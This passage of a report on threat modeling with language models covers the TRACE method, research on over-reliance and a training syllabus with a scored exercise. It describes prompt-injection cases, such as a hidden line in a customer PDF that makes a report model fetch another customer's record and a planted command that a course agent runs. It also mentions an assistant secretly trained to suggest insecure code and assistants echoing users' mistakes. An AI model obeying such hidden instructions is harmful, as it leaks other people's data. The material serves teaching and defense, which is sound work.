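Shostack tried a version of this approach on a user story, a short statement of what someone wants from a product. In the original story, a user wanted to add, view and remove items in a list. The chatbot couldn't open the security checklist it had been asked to apply, but it rewrote the story anyway so that a "privileged user" could "securely" do the same things. A developer can't tell from "securely" what to build, and "privileged" takes the feature away from ordinary users. In a conversation, a developer can object at once, but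 might have built the new story if a tool had filed it automatically.

### Compared with an untrained team or no threat model

Shostack doubts that chatbots will produce decent threat models soon. In *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, he argues that their output is both confident and tedious, so readers are inclined to believe it and too bored to check it. But according to Shostack + Friends, an LLM might still improve a product's security if the alternative is an untrained team or no threat modeling at all.

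The table supports that concession. A company with no threat model gets the most new threats for the least reading, and even inexperienced reviewers would probably keep most of the real ones. The list can also introduce a team to attacks it had never heard of. A developer at the firm that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied, for example, had never heard of prompt injection. But these readers are also the least able to notice what is missing from the list, so Shostack + Friends want developers to know enough threat modeling to question an odd answer.

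The danger for such a team is false assurance. A team that knows it has no threat model might plan a penetration test before launch, then cancel it after the tool produces a list of 18 threats. If the test would have found an attack missing from the list, the tool has made the product less safe, even though most of its advice was sound. This risk is much smaller if the team uses the list in addition to its existing checks.

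### The case for full automation

For many products, the realistic alternative to a threat model made with a language model's help is one that nobody has updated. In *Threat Modeling with LLMs*, the Carnegie Mellon researcher describes the manual process as several sessions of several hours with security engineers, developers and business staff, repeated whenever the system changes. Few teams will do that for every release. An agent that reads the repository can run after every change, and the researcher expects such agents to need less and less help from people. William Dupre, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, is more cautious in TechTarget's *How to operationalize threat modeling with AI*. He would automate repetitive work such as mapping components and listing threats, but keep human oversight and involve technical and business staff.

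Running the tool more often doesn't reduce the time needed to read its output. Reading a new list of 40 threats in full every week would take about 173 hours a year, nearly as much as six of the 30-hour workshops. Showing only the changes since the previous week would help, but some of those changes would be noise, because the same prompt can produce different lists.

Automation is most convincing where a test can replace the human reviewer. For example, the company can test after every change whether the lookup returns another customer's record. It has no such test for an account manager who might sell order histories, so a fully automated process would either accumulate unresolved threats of this kind or drop them.

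### TRACE: models draft, people decide

Beyer (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes a method that gives the drafting to language models and the important judgments to senior reviewers. Beyer developed it at Oak Security through work on blockchain-based services, where a few people often control valuable assets. The name stands for the five kinds of object in its model of a system:

| Object | Example in the report service |
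|---|---|
| **T**hreat actors | A customer who hides instructions in a PDF |
| **R**oles | Account managers, who can edit customer records |
| **A**ssets | The customer records |
| **C**ritical invariants (properties that must always hold) | No customer ever receives another customer's data |
| **E**dges (places where data, trust or control crosses over) | The flow from the message store to the report writer |

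At each edge, the analyst asks what happens if the source of the data is already compromised. Asking this about the flow from the message store leads directly to the PDF attack. TRACE also has the analyst ask what harm people could do with permissions they legitimately hold, which identifies the threat from the dishonest account manager.

Language models extract these objects from the company's documents, propose STRIDE threats, draft attack trees and link each claim to its evidence. If nobody can trace a claim to a source, the team removes it, labels it an assumption or records an open question. Senior reviewers approve the work at six gates: the scope, the model of the system, the ranked threats, the attack trees, the ways people could collude, and the recommendations. Beyer doesn't let the team use AI output directly as a final invariant, severity rating, recommendation, conclusion about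 collusion or claim that an attack is possible.

The evidence supports linking claims to their sources. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the line of code that restricts the lookup makes a claim about the lookup easy to check. Links don't help reviewers find a threat that is missing from the draft, because there is no claim to trace.

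The order of work at the gates is harder to defend. People rely less on an AI if they have to decide before they see its recommendation, as *Trusting the Tool* also reports. But in TRACE, the models extract candidate invariants first, and the reviewer then approves and adds to them. If the models' draft leaves out the rule about other customers' data, the reviewer may leave it out too, and every later ranking will be worse.

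Before opening the model's draft, the reviewer could write down the invariants and the five most serious threats, then compare them with the model's. For a system as small as the report service, this might take 15 minutes. Doing this would reduce over-reliance on the model but not eliminate it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy and the general public made their own identification before receiving advice, and some still switched to a wrong recommendation. The rate of this error was 3.9% in one sample and 9.0% in the other. The study used a military task, not a security review, and didn't measure errors of omission.

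Leaving severity ratings to people is reasonable because they have information that the model may lack, such as which customers compete with one another, and because a company can hold them responsible for accepting a risk. The reason is not that research shows people rate severity more accurately, and Beyer acknowledges that different analysts may not reach the same ratings. But to decide whether an attack is possible, the reviewer should ask for a test wherever the system allows one.

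TRACE's six gates also put most of the reading on senior staff, who are in short supply and whose time costs the most. They probably make fewer mistakes than the students in the pilots, but nobody has tested this at TRACE's gates. Beyer says the method has support from professional practice but no controlled study, and that automation bias at the gates remains possible. A company can run a small test by adding a few invented threats to a draft, removing a known real one, and counting how many of the changes the reviewer catches.

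## What training for this work should include

A reviewer who knows the report service well can strike out a threat to a database the service doesn't have. Noticing that the PDF attack is missing from a list also requires knowing how attackers manipulate language models. A course can teach both subjects, but people don't always apply what they know without a reminder.

*Aware but Unprepared* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied 61 undergraduates, 51 of whom had completed security coursework. The students wrote two short programs with an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly trained to suggest insecure code. The instructions didn't mention security. In the first task 58 students submitted the planted weakness, and in the second 60 did. Of the 31 students who had said beforehand that they distrusted the security of AI-generated code, 28 submitted the weakness in the first task.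 Lectures and warnings are therefore not enough, and learners need practice in checking AI output.

### Existing courses

Shostack + Associates taught a four-day course at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. According to Price's *What to Expect*, participants first work through the four questions and complete a whole threat model. Late on the second day, they begin to see how language models can help and learn how developers build and run them. The third day covers threats to language models. On the fourth day, participants use language models to describe systems, find threats and choose fixes.

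The company's two-day course on AI systems is for people who already know the four questions. Novack, who designed it with Shoshana Cox, starts with data science: how data pipelines work, how developers train models, how models behave differently from ordinary software, and how companies build models into products. He avoids teaching a list of threats because lists go out of date quickly. An engineer who understands why prompt injection works can predict that a calendar invitation could carry the same attack as a PDF. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling Intensive Using LLMs* describes a third course, which is open only to people with threat modeling experience and has them compare the output of several AI systems.

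*A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes a related course at Portland State University in which students try out models, build small applications with them, attack those applications, and finally use models for security work such as finding vulnerabilities. The tasks in the last part have known answers, so students can tell whether a plausible result is correct. Aalto University's *Threats and Risks*, part of a Finnish online course, suggests using a language model to find threats much earlier, right after it introduces the four questions and before it explains STRIDE.

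These courses show what instructors think is worth teaching, which is weaker evidence than a measured result. Some instructors also have something to sell. Yun (2026), who works for Shostack + Associates, reports in *Threat Modeling Intensive with Complete AI* that everyone in the company's trainings is at least a little confused about language models, including people who use them daily. Yun gives this as a reason to sign up. The confusion may well be real, but people who feel unsure about a subject are also more likely to take a course on it.

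### Whether to start without the tools

One reason to learn threat modeling unaided first is that people need to know a subject to judge a model's answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated only 20% correctly and the very experienced ones 46%, so experience helped a great deal, but even very experienced radiologists were often misled.

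A second reason is that learners who get answers from a model may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. The half who had an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they scored about 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can see that code is wrong and explain why. Reviewing a generated threat takes a similar skill.

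Studies of mathematics found similar results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) let some participants solve fraction problems with GPT-5, then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of two experiments, these participants solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who had worked alone throughout. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high school students. Students who practiced with GPT-4 scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students who practiced alone, but 17% lower on an exam taken without it.

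Other experiments found no harm or a benefit. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI for this scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it, and 3.9 points higher a week later. In a mathematics course on proofs, *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found that earlier access to AI raised homework scores but made no significant difference to exam scores. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined ten studies of programming and found a small average benefit that could easily be zero, though results varied widely between studies.

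The instructions may explain part of the disagreement, because people in a hurry have more reason to let the model do the work. Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and that their pay depended on how well they did.

How people used the AI also mattered. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the four programmers who left all the code to the assistant averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. Contractor and Reyes found that the gains faded for students who had the AI write for them. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, participants who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the more motivated ones may have chosen better ways to use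 it.

There are also good reasons to use language models from the start. Learners can't practice judging generated threats without seeing any, and many already use a chatbot at work. A course that keeps models out for two days leaves less time to work on the mistakes participants will face when they return to their jobs.

A short unaided attempt before each use of the model would address most of these concerns. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo, 2026) tested a system that decided when each student could use AI during a reading task. Among 105 students, those with timed access did better on the final test than those with unrestricted access. The paper draws on the theory of productive failure, which holds that people learn more from an explanation after struggling with the problem themselves. The study doesn't establish that timed access teaches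 more than having no AI at all, and it didn't involve security.

No study appears to have compared different orders for teaching threat modeling. On present evidence, beginners should first complete one small threat model by hand, so that they know what the work involves. After that, they can use a language model in every exercise, as long as they write down their own answer first.

### A syllabus

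| Topic | Why learners need it | Task on the report service |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the system and its boundaries | People who have drawn a system can spot parts that a model invents | Draw the nine flows and two trust boundaries by hand |
| How models and agents work | Learners can predict new attacks instead of memorizing old ones | Follow a hidden line from the PDF to the model's input |
| Threats specific to LLM systems | STRIDE won't bring an unfamiliar attack to mind | Carry out the PDF attack on a test copy |
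| Writing narrow requests | The answers are easier to check | Ask who can influence one flow and what could happen next |
| Judging output | A well-written threat can be wrong, and a long list can be incomplete | Accept or reject 20 threats and give a reason for each |
| Tracing claims to evidence | A real safeguard and an imaginary one sound the same | Find the code that restricts the lookup, or show that there is none |
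| The analyzing tool's permissions and confidentiality | The tool reads strangers' text and stores the company's weaknesses | List what the tool can read, change and send, then remove what it doesn't need |
| Knowing when to stop | Producing more threats is easier than checking them | Decide whether another run is worth reading |

The time spent on each topic should depend on the learners. Yun says that developers are comfortable drawing a system on a whiteboard but can get stuck on "What can go wrong?" after listing SQL injection and one or two other familiar attacks. Security staff may need more time on how models work.

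Learners can study the second and third topics together by carrying out an attack themselves. Feng and Baker-Robinson's students work with an agent that can search documents and run commands. One document about a Pokémon contains a planted command, written in the format the agent uses for its own next step. When a user asks about the Pokémon, the agent reads the document and runs the command. Students also compare an agent that can send any query to a database with one whose only tool looks up a single user's entry, which is the same restriction the report service needs.

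Some evidence supports teaching people to make narrow requests. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students judged a model's answers more accurately when the prompt was specific. A lesson on using AI increased this advantage and made students less willing to accept vague prompts. Two of the three students who avoided the first weakness in Park and colleagues' study did so by naming a secure encryption method in their request. But a learner has to know that the method exists before asking for it.

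Having to write down a reason can make people more selective about the AI suggestions they accept. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a short proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted the flawed ones 65% of the time. Students who also had to give a reason accepted them 41% of the time, and they accepted just as many of the sound ones. Many of the reasons were superficial, so in threat modeling an instructor can also ask for a line of code or a setting, which is harder to make up.

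To teach engineers about the analyzing tool's permissions, an instructor could adapt an activity from the University of Washington Tacoma, described in *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026). Students had to approve, reject or require changes to three agent skills, which are add-ons that contain written instructions and sometimes code. They made this choice before seeing the results of a security scanner. The code in all three skills was harmless, and the risk lay in the instructions and settings, one of which let the agent act without asking the user. Students who found nothing wrong with the code tended to conclude that the skill was safe. The same exercise works for an analyzing tool, where an engineer could check the code and overlook an instruction to post every finding publicly.

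### An exercise on the report service

This exercise lets learners practice most of the syllabus in about half a day. The instructor prepares a diagram of the report service, a one-page description, the code for the lookup and the configuration files. The instructor also writes a key of 12 real threats and asks a colleague to check it. Mbaka and Tuma had two researchers write the threats for their experiment and two others verify them, but some of the answers were still debatable. Learners should therefore be free to challenge the key, and the instructor should add any real threat it lacks.

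1. Each learner works alone for 30 minutes without a language model, writes a list of threats and hands in a copy.
2. The learner gives a model the description and the same prompt in three new sessions.
3. The learner merges the three outputs into one list and notes which runs produced each threat.
4. The learner accepts or rejects each generated threat, with a one-sentence reason and a piece of evidence where there is any. The accepted threats and the learner's own make up the final list.
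5. The instructor hands out a reference list that contains planted errors. The learner marks the final list against it and looks for mistakes in the reference list too.
6. The instructor reveals the key and the planted errors.

Learners should keep their own list of threats out of the prompt. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) describes a study in which 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. The assistant tended to repeat the users' mistakes. Training in how to write prompts reduced this but didn't eliminate it.

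The instructor puts errors in the reference list because a learner who has just rejected a chatbot's mistakes may still copy an answer sheet without checking it. The instructor removes three real threats and adds two imaginary ones: theft of documents from a vector database, and phishing through the model's email tool. The service has no vector database, and its model has no email tool. The instructor also adds a false note to the entry on forged emails, saying that the mail intake verifies every sender.

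Suppose one learner gets these results:

| Real threat | Own list | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Reference list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor forges a customer's address | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a false note |
| Hidden line in a PDF fetches another customer's record | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faulty query puts B's orders in A's report | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3,000-page PDF ties up the report writer | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
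| Malicious PDF exploits a flaw in the PDF reader | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacker takes over an account manager's login | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Account manager sells order histories | Yes | No | No | No | Removed |
| Account manager denies having changed a record | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Report contains a figure that is in no record | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier's PDF, forwarded by a customer, slants the report | No | No | Yes | No | Removed |
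| Intruder reads old attachments in the message store | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Report draws bad advice from accurate figures | No | No | No | No | Removed |

Together, the three runs found 10 of the 12 real threats. Run 2 found two that run 1 had missed, but run 3 added none, so a fourth run of the same prompt is probably not worth reading. The two threats they all missed concern an employee's motives and the quality of the advice, and the diagram shows neither. A narrower question, such as what harm an account manager could do with permitted access, is more likely to help than another run.

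The merged list also contains 12 wrong threats. The learner accepts four of these and nine of the ten real ones, but rejects the supplier's PDF because only one run produced it. Adding the account manager who sells order histories, from the learner's own list, brings the final list to 14 threats, of which 10 are real. The instructor scores it like this:

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Real threats missing from the final list | 2 of 12 |
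| Wrong generated threats accepted | 4 of 12 |
| Real generated threats rejected | 1 of 10 |
| Planted errors found in the reference list | 3 of 6 |
| Decisions with evidence that someone else can check | 15 of 22 |

The learner found the two imaginary threats by reading the configuration and noticed that the account manager was missing. The learner missed the false note about verified senders, although reading the code for the mail intake would have exposed it. The false note is the most serious of the mistakes, because a team that believed it would not fix the vulnerability to forged emails.

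Learners get no points for long lists or polished writing, since a model can supply both. Before revealing the answer key, the instructor can also ask them to estimate how many of the 12 threats they found, because learners who are sure they found everything will stop looking too early. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022), a plan for a study of students, includes similar questions about how correct and complete the students think their work is.

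### Testing whether the training works

A course can measure its effect by giving learners a list of generated threats before and after the training and counting the real threats they reject and the wrong ones they accept. It needs both counts because training can make people more suspicious of all threats, real or wrong. Suppose a list has 10 real and 10 wrong threats, and a learner accepts 9 real and 6 wrong ones before the course, then 6 real and 3 wrong ones afterwards. The learner now accepts half as many wrong threats but still makes 13 correct judgments out of 20, so is no better at telling real threats from wrong ones. The test should also use lists with some real threats removed, since judging the threats on a list doesn't show whether someone can notice missing ones.

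The tests before and after the course should use different systems, because learners would remember the answers if they saw the same one twice. Half of the learners can start with one system and half with the other, in case one is harder. A comparison group should take both tests before starting the course, because people may improve just from having taken a test once.

There is very little evidence on whether training improves people's work. Shostack + Associates' course descriptions list the skills taught but include no test results. Wen and colleagues' students felt more confident after the activity, but only 11 of the 22 answered both surveys, and the researchers didn't score their decisions. Park and colleagues showed students the weaknesses in their code and then asked again about trust. Among the 21 students who could be matched across both surveys, the number who distrusted the security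 of AI-generated code rose from 10 to 15. The researchers didn't test whether these students then wrote safer code, and very few of those who distrusted AI-generated code at the start had avoided the weaknesses.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. Half of them received ChatGPT's advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and their diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than those of physicians who received the advice unaltered. The course may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, but it didn't fully protect them from the errors.

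A test at the end of a course also measures people when they are most alert. Some months after the course, a company could give its reviewers the planted-error test proposed earlier for TRACE, without telling them which draft contains the errors. Someone has to remove the planted errors before engineers act on the draft.
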